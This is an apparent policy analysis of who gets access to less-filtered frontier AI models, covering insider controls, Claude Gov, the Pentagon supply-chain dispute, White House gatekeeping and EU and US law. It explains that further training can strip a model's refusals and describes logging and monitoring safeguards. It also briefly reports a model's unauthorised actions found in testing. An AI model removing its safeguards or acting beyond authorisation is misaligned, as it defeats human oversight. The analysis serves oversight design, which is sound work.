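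The public still can't check most of what METR saw, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details would show other companies how to go faster and so increase the danger.

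That is a reasonable defence of withholding research methods, but it is less convincing for the headline figure. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two and added that a figure above two was plausible. Publishing that addition would hardly have helped a rival build a better model.

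METR saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration over the next 12 months, but said it lacked confidence in this conclusion.

### The argument after Mythos

Forethought's report appeared a year before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In spring 2026, one writer on AI governance reconsidered the argument and thought that Mythos made some of the report's scenarios more plausible, because a few people could now do damage that used to take a large team. A group like that wouldn't need overwhelming force if it could disable the right computer systems during a political crisis.

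This version relies on a weaker first premise, since the AI only has to be good at hacking. It also supports a weaker conclusion, because a group that causes chaos by cutting off a capital's phones for a day still has to persuade the army and the civil service to obey it.

The writer was more worried about who decides on access. Project Glasswing gave the owners of important software time to repair it, which makes a sudden attack less likely to succeed. But it also left Anthropic to judge which organisations were important enough to protect. Plotters might try to pressure or infiltrate the company that held the model, which would be easier than building their own.

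### Would open access be safer?

If exclusive access is the danger, the simplest answer is to give everyone access. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict controls on powerful models would concentrate power in the few organisations that kept full access. Everyone else would get only restricted versions, and the imbalance would grow. Researchers made a similar complaint about the hidden limits in Fable 5.

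The Stimson Center's article argues that restricting access to Mythos gains little time, because other companies will soon have similar models, and draws money and attention away from repairing vulnerable systems. It recommends that governments instead invest in faster patching and support open models, which a large community can inspect. But it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

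The standard reply is that open access also spreads dangerous skills. A company can close a customer's account, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded, and further training can remove a model's refusals. Defences also take time. Glasswing's members found serious flaws much faster than maintainers could patch them, and a criminal with the same model during those months would have had many unpatched flaws to exploit. The delay would be worse in biology, where a defence may require developing and distributing a vaccine.

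Both sides are right about the danger that concerns them, but there are more options than giving access to one company or to everyone. Forethought's report compares four options for who holds a dangerous skill. If a single party has it, the risk of a coup is very high, and if the whole public has it, so do terrorists. If several independent and trusted parties have it, they can watch each other while the number of possible leaks stays small. If nobody has it, the filters must be impossible to remove, because otherwise the first person to remove them becomes the single holder.

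### Securing models against executives

Davidson and colleagues treat senior executives as the most serious insider threat because executives can demand permissions that other employees have to request. Their report suggests that staff should use unfiltered models only through a system that logs and monitors their use, or only with several people's permission. A company could also avoid making such models, but it would then struggle to measure what its filters block.

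Training is a loophole in all of these arrangements. Researchers routinely train models further, and anyone who can do this may be able to remove a model's refusals. The report recommends more approvals for projects that use more computing power, because a large project could produce a more dangerous unfiltered model. It also proposes that a team inside the company test the controls by trying to obtain an unfiltered model without permission, under realistic conditions.

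The company can also record a digital fingerprint of a model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and store it in several places. Regular checks would then reveal tampering but not misuse of the original model, so the company needs the logs as well.

An ordinary access rule fails when the person it restrains can dismiss the person who enforces it. If two approvers both report to the chief executive, they amount to one approver when she makes the request. At least one person who can refuse her should work outside her chain of command, and someone outside the company should receive a copy of the logs. These measures would add almost no burden on a normal day and would make it much harder to change the rules quietly.

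### Sharing abilities among independent parties

Forethought's report proposes giving different groups access to different AI skills. General strategic advice would be public if possible, because advice available to everyone gives nobody an advantage. Hacking skills would go first to those who protect critical systems, and then more widely. Several government bodies would oversee weapons research. AI research skills would go to employees in many teams and to outside auditors, who need them to detect tampering with a model.

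Anthropic's current arrangements match this advice for hacking but not for AI research, where outside auditors know of no exemption they could apply for. These auditors may have to judge the work of a model far better than the one they are allowed to use.

Nardo would like outside safety researchers, auditors and their funders to get the same models as a company's own staff. There are many candidates, and Nardo leaves open whether giving access to three to five of them would bring most of the benefit or whether it is worth pushing for all of them. Nardo also thought there was perhaps a 10% chance that Mythos-level models would be the last that almost anyone could buy. Anthropic has since updated its public model twice, so this hasn't happened, but internal models have also improved.

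One researcher who replied to Nardo added that employees should want outsiders to have access too. Their own company may not be in the lead when safety research matters most, and even a leading company may limit its best model to a small group, so employees who help outsiders get access today might be outsiders themselves in two years.

When a company has good reasons to refuse, Davidson and colleagues want several trusted parties to see how insiders use the model. An auditor who reads the logs doesn't have the same power as the user, but can warn others.

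### Models that refuse to help anyone seize power

A model could also refuse to take part. If AI systems replace the soldiers and officials who might have disobeyed illegal orders, developers could train the systems to disobey such orders. Forethought's report recommends that models follow the law and refuse to help anyone bypass a company's security or give another model a secret loyalty. A model that works for a business shouldn't help executives escape oversight by the board or shareholders. A model might even alert outsiders when someone asks it for help with a coup.

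These rules are hard to write. A ban on breaking the law wouldn't stop a leader who gains power through legal loopholes, and in a constitutional crisis the two sides disagree about what the law says. If the model settles unclear cases by following the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, or by deferring to a committee, those people have too much power. If it interprets the text for itself, a clever user may find a loophole. Davidson and colleagues don't claim to have solved this, and recommend testing models on as many strange cases as possible.

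A request to train a model with a secret loyalty can also look innocent, since a safety researcher may need such a model to practise detecting secret loyalties. Blocking every such request would obstruct people trying to prevent coups. The report suggests allowing this work but logging it, then comparing it with the person's official duties.

#### What the companies' own rules cover

Anthropic has adopted a version of this idea. Since January 2026, its constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, has forbidden Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. Claude should also refuse to help with lesser abuses of this kind, even if Anthropic asks. The constitution's reason is much the same as the fourth premise above, that people who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and that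 Claude should be as free to refuse as those others were. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it by a fair process, whether courts or elections can still check it, and whether the person is acting openly.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, is more general. In the 2025 text, OpenAI promises that in all deployments it will not allow uses of its models that undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. OpenAI is promising to limit what it permits, whereas Anthropic instructs its model to refuse Anthropic itself.

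Anthropic's constitution includes a rule against helping the company's leaders seize power, but it covers only mainline, general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Mythos 5 has the same weights as the public Fable 5, so it presumably keeps its training in the constitution even with some classifiers off. A helpful-only model is meant to do what the user says, so the version that would be most useful to those leaders may lack the rule.

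Testers need a model that will answer questions about pathogens and exploits, but few need one that will help an executive deceive the board. A company could keep the refusal to help with such deception in nearly every internal version of its model, and require outside approval for any version without it. The model would sometimes misjudge a request, and a skilled insider could probably train the refusal away, though doing so would take time and effort and might leave evidence.

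### Who controls the company

All these measures require someone who can overrule the people in charge. In most public companies, shareholders elect a board, and the board can replace the chief executive. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, which Fortune described in October 2026, sets up a different arrangement.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, so ordinary shareholders have almost no say. The seven co-founders hold that share through their own holding company, and they can give away most of their wealth without losing the vote. Their control ends only after the number of co-founders in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days.

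This arrangement has one clear security advantage, which is that nobody can gain control of the unfiltered models by buying Anthropic's shares on the stock market. It also means that investors alarmed by the founders' conduct couldn't vote them out. The main formal check inside the company is the board majority that the trust elects. The trust's power to elect that majority has no end date, but the company's rules allow that power to be amended, so the strength of the check depends on who can amend it and whether the trustees can block the amendments.

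Seven founders are safer than one because any of them might object. But over time the group could shrink to three people who have worked together for years and tend to agree.

The directors also need to know which models exist and who uses them. A director who has never heard of an unreleased model can't ask who uses it, and one who relies on the chief executive for information will be the last to hear about the chief executive's own access. The trust's directors could ask the team that keeps the logs to send them directly a regular list of everyone, including the founders, who has used a model with its filters off.

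## Governments as privileged users and as gatekeepers

A company's directors can ask which employees have used a model with its filters off, but they can't ask this about the staff of a government agency that runs the model on its own classified network. The company may be unable to see any of the questions asked there. Governments also differ from other customers because they can give the company orders, including orders about whom else it may serve. An agency may have good reasons to want fuller answers for itself but still be a poor judge of who else should get them.

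### Claude Gov

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. A public model suits them badly because it may refuse to discuss a secret document even with someone cleared to read it. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models only for US national security agencies that work in classified environments. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". They are also better at the languages and cybersecurity data that intelligence analysts use, and Anthropic says they had the same safety tests as its other models.

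Only the reduced refusals count as differential access, because the language skills are a difference in capability.

The most detailed account of Claude Gov's filters comes from a lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that the commercial Claude is protected by its training, real-time safeguards that detect and sometimes interrupt harmful use, and a usage policy that customers agree to follow. On Claude Gov, the real-time safeguard only records a risk score for each prompt and can't interrupt the model. Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores, and it can't change or shut down a model after delivering it.

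Anthropic therefore monitors the Pentagon less than it monitors a vetted security firm, which normally has to let Anthropic keep its data and look for misuse. This difference is hard to avoid, because few people would want a private company's reviewers to read war plans. But it means someone inside the state, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee, has to do the checking that Anthropic can't.

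Civilian agencies can need fuller answers too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the service to suit the agency's mission and expertise. This problem resembles a vetted biologist's, and an exemption can solve it without a secret model.

### Exceptions written into contracts

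Anthropic can also relax its usage policy for a government. It had begun to do so by June 2024, when its *Expanding access to Claude for government* described contractual exceptions for "carefully selected government agencies".

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (March 16, 2026) gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of a use Anthropic may allow. It states that all other restrictions remain, including those on weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. To decide whether an agency qualifies, Anthropic considers how well the model suits the task, the agency's legal powers, its safeguards against misuse and mistakes, how much independent and democratic oversight it faces, and whether it will keep talking to Anthropic.

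According to the court record, the terms for the Pentagon's suppliers were looser. By January 2026, they allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection as well as intelligence analysis. The two accounts may be compatible, because Anthropic might not count lawful military hacking as "malicious" and the help page covers only models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower level in the company's scale of dangerous capabilities. But anyone who relied on the help page would have underestimated what the military was allowed to do with Claude.

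A contract sets what the customer may do with a model, but the model's responses depend on its training, so it may refuse an analyst who has permission or answer one who doesn't. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy on the Pentagon, so it relied on the Pentagon's promise to follow it.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all its restrictions except those on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use"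 clause in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic defended its two limits on different grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. That objection could stop applying as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that existing law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible. For example, an agency may lawfully hold far more records about citizens than its staff could read, but a model could read them all. Requiring surveillance to be lawful therefore protects people less than it did when surveillance took a great deal of human labour.

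The Pentagon's best argument was about emergencies. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, stated in court papers that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits, but that officials would have had to call the company in real time to request one. If so, a company employee could have delayed a military operation while deciding whether to agree. The district court, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operations beyond its two usage limits. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

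On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

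Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designation on March 3.

#### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Given Hegseth's January order, OpenAI presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause. The agreement reportedly also included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He wasn't a neutral judge, since he had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI.

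A safety layer may restrain the Pentagon more than Anthropic's contract did if OpenAI runs the layer and can see when it acts, because Anthropic couldn't tell whether the Pentagon was keeping its promise. If the Pentagon can switch the layer off, or if the layer blocks only unlawful uses, it restrains the Pentagon little more than the law already does.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, which define a supply chain risk differently. The courts reached opposite results.

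| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate an information technology product |
| Court | Northern District of California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
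| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld by two judges to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond first. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government largely abandoned this claim once Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models.

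Lin also found the government's conduct inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. The morning after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here". Other agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model. Lin noted that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier, which Anthropic never disputed.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit took a broader view of what counts as a risk. The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, and that the law doesn't require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports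 that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The majority's reading could apply well beyond Anthropic, because nearly every developer trains its models to refuse something. The majority has a point that a refusal in the middle of an operation does the same damage whatever the motive. But unlike a saboteur, a supplier that discloses a limit lets the buyer test for it and use another product for that job. How much that helps depends on whether the buyer has another product ready.

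#### Where the case stands

Under the two rulings, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the Washington ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. Contractors' other business is also safer than Hegseth's announcement suggested. The Justice Department told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* nevertheless advises defence contractors to treat the remaining ban as an active requirement.

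On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the panel had applied a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

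The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch, though three cases are a small sample.

The Pentagon hasn't softened its position. On the same day, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, which are broader than the two limits in the court record. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said not for "war activities" or anything else Anthropic refused to do.

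### How Washington began to choose customers

While the Pentagon was giving up Claude, other officials were gaining influence over who else could use the newest models. On June 2, 2026, the White House published an executive order on advanced AI and security that set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence research institute RUSI.

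A month of early access gives the government time to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems. Early access alone doesn't give officials a say over customers, but they gained one soon afterwards.

#### The June 12 directive

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. An online service rarely knows its users' nationalities, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

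The government worried that adversaries might exploit a jailbreak. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of research by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, on Fable 5. He found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't already pose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Officials may have had intelligence that Stamos hadn't seen. If they did, someone independent needed to examine it, because the decision affected every Fable 5 customer.

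Two weeks later the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5, the less filtered version of the model, to some trusted US organisations, while Fable 5, the filtered version for the public, stayed off. The measure, which was prompted by a weakness in the filters, had briefly widened the gap between privileged users and everyone else.

#### The GPT-5.6 preview

On June 26 OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers at the government's request. OpenAI had judged that the model didn't cross the company's risk threshold, though it acknowledged there could be unforeseen risks.

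Reports differ on how the customers were chosen. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Trump administration had approved them, which would mean officials had a veto. TechCentral reported that OpenAI had shared its partners' details with the authorities, which would leave the choice with the company. A comment by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggests that officials had a veto. He thought extensive safety testing was reasonable, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

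OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and argued that it shouldn't become the default. The company worried that developers, security professionals and international partners would lose access to tools they needed.

#### The trusted partner list

By mid-July the government's influence extended to the companies' own access programmes. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that new partners in Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

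A company might reasonably doubt that it could refuse, because the administration had recently ordered an end to foreign access to one developer's newest models and had told every agency to stop buying that developer's products. RUSI also points out that companies have commercial reasons to cooperate, because a good relationship with the government can win them contracts.

The administration finalised its testing framework in August but hadn't published it by September 10, according to CBS News. That month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described a place on the trusted partner list as perhaps one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, and reported confusion about the programme outside the administration. Applicants who don't know the criteria have a strong incentive to look for someone with connections to the officials.

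By December 2026, the government had also joined Anthropic's regular vetting of applicants for the highest cyber tier and the programme for biologists. These arrangements are clearer than the June preview because Anthropic publishes what applicants must submit. Rejected applicants may still not know whether Anthropic or the government objected.

### The request about British testers

The UK AI Security Institute routinely tests AI models before release. Mint reported in September 2026, citing Politico, that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give the institute their newest models until the US government had tested them.

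A senior US official said the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before sharing them with partners. Anthropic appears to have complied. It didn't give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it described as available only to a set of US organisations. The institute still had some early access, since it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

If the American tests take only a few days, the request does Britain little harm. The harm is much greater if the institute gets a model only after its release, because the institute's findings then come too late to affect that release. Its earlier findings on Fable 5's filters and Mythos 5's unauthorised actions are examples of what could be lost. An American agency might have found the same problems, but testers in another country are less exposed to pressure from American officials.

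RUSI warns that such restrictions also encourage other countries to build their own models or rely on open ones, many of them Chinese. If that happens, the United States will have less influence over who gets dangerous answers than it had before it tightened the rules.

### Who has the better claim to decide?

The argument for government control starts with the government's electoral mandate, which the managers of Anthropic and OpenAI don't have. If a less filtered model helps someone attack a power grid, elected officials have to deal with the consequences, and voters can remove them if they do it badly.

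Governments also have information that AI companies lack. An intelligence agency may know that a seemingly legitimate security firm works for a foreign spy service, which an AI company is unlikely to learn from the firm's business registration and two client references. A government can also compare the needs of hospitals, banks and water systems across the country, including those that have never heard of Glasswing.

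Courts recognise some of this advantage. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges didn't want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war, and considered the financial risk to one company relatively contained. That is a good reason for caution about military purchasing, but a much weaker one when officials decide which bank or software company may use a model.

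#### Why a mandate isn't enough

Voters and courts can hold officials to account only for decisions they can see. Suppose the government approves a bank for access after its chairman donated to the president's campaign, and rejects a rival bank that criticised the president. There may be a sound security reason, but nobody outside the government can tell if the criteria are unpublished.

This worry is more than speculative, because in the Pentagon case the California court found that the same administration had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. Anthropic could prove this partly because the president and Hegseth had announced their reasons on social media, and because the law required Hegseth to put his determination in writing. A firm left off an unpublished list would have no announcement and perhaps no written decision to show a judge. If the government acted through a nominally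 voluntary programme, the firm might not know whom to sue.

The US government's electoral mandate also doesn't come from everyone its decisions affect. The June 12 directive applied to foreign nationals, who can't vote in American elections, and the delay for the UK institute affects people who rely on British tests. The US government may be right to put its own citizens' security first, but that makes it an odd choice as sole gatekeeper for models that people use worldwide.

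Officials both use less filtered models and control who else gets them. Agencies that benefit from these models have a reason to keep them from rivals and critics, and this conflict of interest becomes far more serious if officials try to seize power.

#### What companies do better and worse

Developers know their models better than anyone else. They can see which requests a filter blocks, spot unusual patterns across thousands of accounts, and change a faulty rule within weeks. They can also limit access by subject and by account, whereas Lutnick's directive divided users only by nationality.

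Competition is also a modest safeguard, because a security firm that Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI. A firm that the government rejects for both programmes has no comparable alternative.

But a company also has customers to please and competitors to hold back, and its expertise doesn't extend to politics. Suppose two factions each claim to be the lawful government of a country, and both ask for a less filtered model to protect its power grid. The company could choose one and strengthen it against the other, or refuse both and leave the grid exposed. The company's technical knowledge gives it no authority to decide who governs the country. A similar problem develops more slowly when an elected government that already has access starts to dismantle its courts.

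Companies can therefore reasonably do the routine vetting, and a government can reasonably block an applicant when it has specific intelligence about them. Someone else should be able to overturn the decisions of either.

### What an independent body would add

An independent body could publish the criteria for both companies and officials, and hear appeals from applicants rejected by either. Its reviewers would need security clearances, so that an official couldn't end an appeal by calling the evidence secret. They might not be able to show the applicant that evidence, but they could confirm that it existed and justified the refusal.

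The body could also find patterns across cases. For example, if small firms failed twice as often as large ones with similar records, or critics of the government failed twice as often as comparable non-critics, it could ask why.

In June 2026 such a body could have examined the jailbreak and any intelligence the government held, then reported within days whether they justified a ban on all foreign users. It might have recommended a narrower measure, such as tighter filters on the kind of request the jailbreak exposed. It would also have given OpenAI a published rule to cite when the company disliked an official's choice of customers. RUSI similarly argues for shared standards because companies that negotiate alone are easier to pressure.

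#### What it would cost

Paying for reviewers is the smallest problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3,000 organisations apply each year and each application takes ten hours to review. The body would need about 19 reviewers, each working 1,600 hours a year. At $300,000 each, including overheads, they would cost roughly $5.6 million a year, a small fraction of the credits that Anthropic set aside for Glasswing.

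Delay is more serious, especially for defenders already under attack. The body should therefore leave routine approvals to the companies and concentrate on appeals and a random sample of decisions. If a tenth of the 3,000 applicants appealed, two reviewers could handle the appeals. In an emergency, the government could block an applicant immediately, but the block would expire after a fixed period unless the body confirmed it.

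The body would also be a target for spies, since its files would identify organisations with dangerous access and describe their weaknesses. It could reduce this risk by leaving most files with the companies and requesting them only when it reviews a case.

Reviewers might also become too cautious. The press will notice if someone the reviewers approved commits a serious attack, but probably not if a defender they rejected fails to prevent one. Publishing how many rejected applicants win their appeals would at least reveal some wrongful rejections.

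The hardest risk to avoid is that the body becomes independent in name only. Its members might hope for jobs at the companies they oversee, or lose their posts if they overrule the president. Fixed terms, appointments by more than one branch of government, and a ban on working for a developer for several years after they leave would help. Foreign applicants would still depend on an American institution, though testing institutes in allied countries could have a formal right to be heard.

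Legislatures, not such a body, should decide whether an army may use autonomous weapons and how far the state may watch its citizens. So far, they have left Hegseth and Amodei to argue over these questions in a contract. Once a legislature has set the limits, someone has to check that agencies keep to them. Claude Gov already records a risk score for each prompt, and security-cleared reviewers from outside the agency could start by reading those scores.

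## What laws and company commitments require

The main AI laws in the European Union and the United States require large developers to assess dangerous models, describe their safeguards and report serious harm. Whether these duties cover unfiltered answers depends largely on how each law defines a few terms, such as "deploy" and "catastrophic risk". The laws don't require a company to get permission before it turns off a filter for a customer, employee or agency.

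### The rules as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose Safety and Security chapter is written for these models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary, but the duties themselves are compulsory. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains that the Commission's AI Office can enforce these duties from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones.

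The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds but doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that late changes replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with text from California's law.

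Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law is the first state law to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audits start a year later.

The table compares these laws with the companies' safety frameworks and with the AI accord, a 2026 agreement between the Trump administration and leading AI companies.

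| Instrument | Internal use | Differences between users | Who receives reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Partly, mostly for models that are also on the market | Yes, as differences between versions of a model | AI Office, plus a public summary where necessary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Yes, if it could cause a catastrophe | Not directly | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence for internal use | $1 million per violation |
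| RAISE Act | Yes, on the same test | Not directly | An office in the Department of Financial Services, in confidence for internal use | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois law | Largely follows the California and New York model | An auditor may find them when checking internal controls | State emergency agency, attorney general and the public | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
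| Company frameworks | Increasingly | Little | Mostly the public | None, except through the state laws |
| AI accord | Yes, for the models' own behaviour | None announced | A board committee reviews compliance | None announced |

For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum European penalty is $300 million, 300 times the $1 million that California can seek for one violation of SB 53. An earlier version of the bill set California's maximum at $10 million, and a California Legislature analysis lists the reduction among the late amendments.

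The state laws may also face federal challenges. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The order doesn't repeal any of these laws, and SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

### Models that stay inside the company

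Many European duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, which means supplying it commercially in the EU for the first time. By then, a signatory of the Code must have finished a full risk assessment and given the AI Office a Model Report describing the model, its risks and its safeguards. A model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company has no plan to release, may never be placed on the market.

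A recital in the AI Act explicitly excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Recitals guide how the law is interpreted but aren't binding by themselves. A model that writes most of the code for a company's products might well be essential to them, but the AI Office would have to argue that it is.

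The Code goes further than the recital. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. They also run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that can include a change in who has access. Each Model Report must outline how the company expects its more advanced models to differ from the current one, so the AI Office could learn about an unreleased model from the report on a public one. However, the Code sets no deadline for reporting on a model that the company does not release.

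*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer by Apollo Research, looked for a way to close this gap without new legislation. It examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU. It found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release, and that a few definitions explicitly mentioned internal use. On the broader reading, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to its own staff, so it must meet any pre-deployment duties before giving them access.

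The broader reading is plausible where a law leaves "deploy" undefined, but not in California or New York. SB 53, which California enacted later in 2025, defines the word as making a model available to a third party, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. Employees aren't third parties, so giving them access doesn't count as deployment. Contractors and outside testers usually are third parties, but both laws exclude access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, which is why these people have it.

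Both states have separate rules for internal use. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer choose that other schedule, but in New York the regulator must agree to it.

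Neither law defines "internal use". A company could argue that 50,000 contractors at outside vendors aren't internal users, and since their access isn't deployment either, neither set of rules would cover them. The duty to send summaries also applies only if the company has made an assessment. When Anthropic assessed its risks in February 2026, it overlooked the contractors' platforms, so an accurate summary of that assessment would have omitted them too.

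The public won't see the summaries. The late amendments to SB 53 removed internal-use assessments from what companies must publish, and both states exempt the summaries from their public records laws. There are good security reasons for this, but it means only a few state employees can notice if a summary omits something.

### What the laws count as a catastrophe

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only some of the dangers from internal use. A "catastrophic risk" has to involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

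The condition about human oversight limits which cyberattacks the definition covers. Someone who leaves an unfiltered agent to attack a power grid by itself is covered. The definition probably excludes anyone who has the model write an exploit and then directs the attack personally, however much damage the attack does, even though cyber filters exist largely to stop such people.

Government use is also mostly outside the two laws, because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A federal agency that uses Claude Gov lawfully therefore creates no catastrophic risk that Anthropic has to report to California. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

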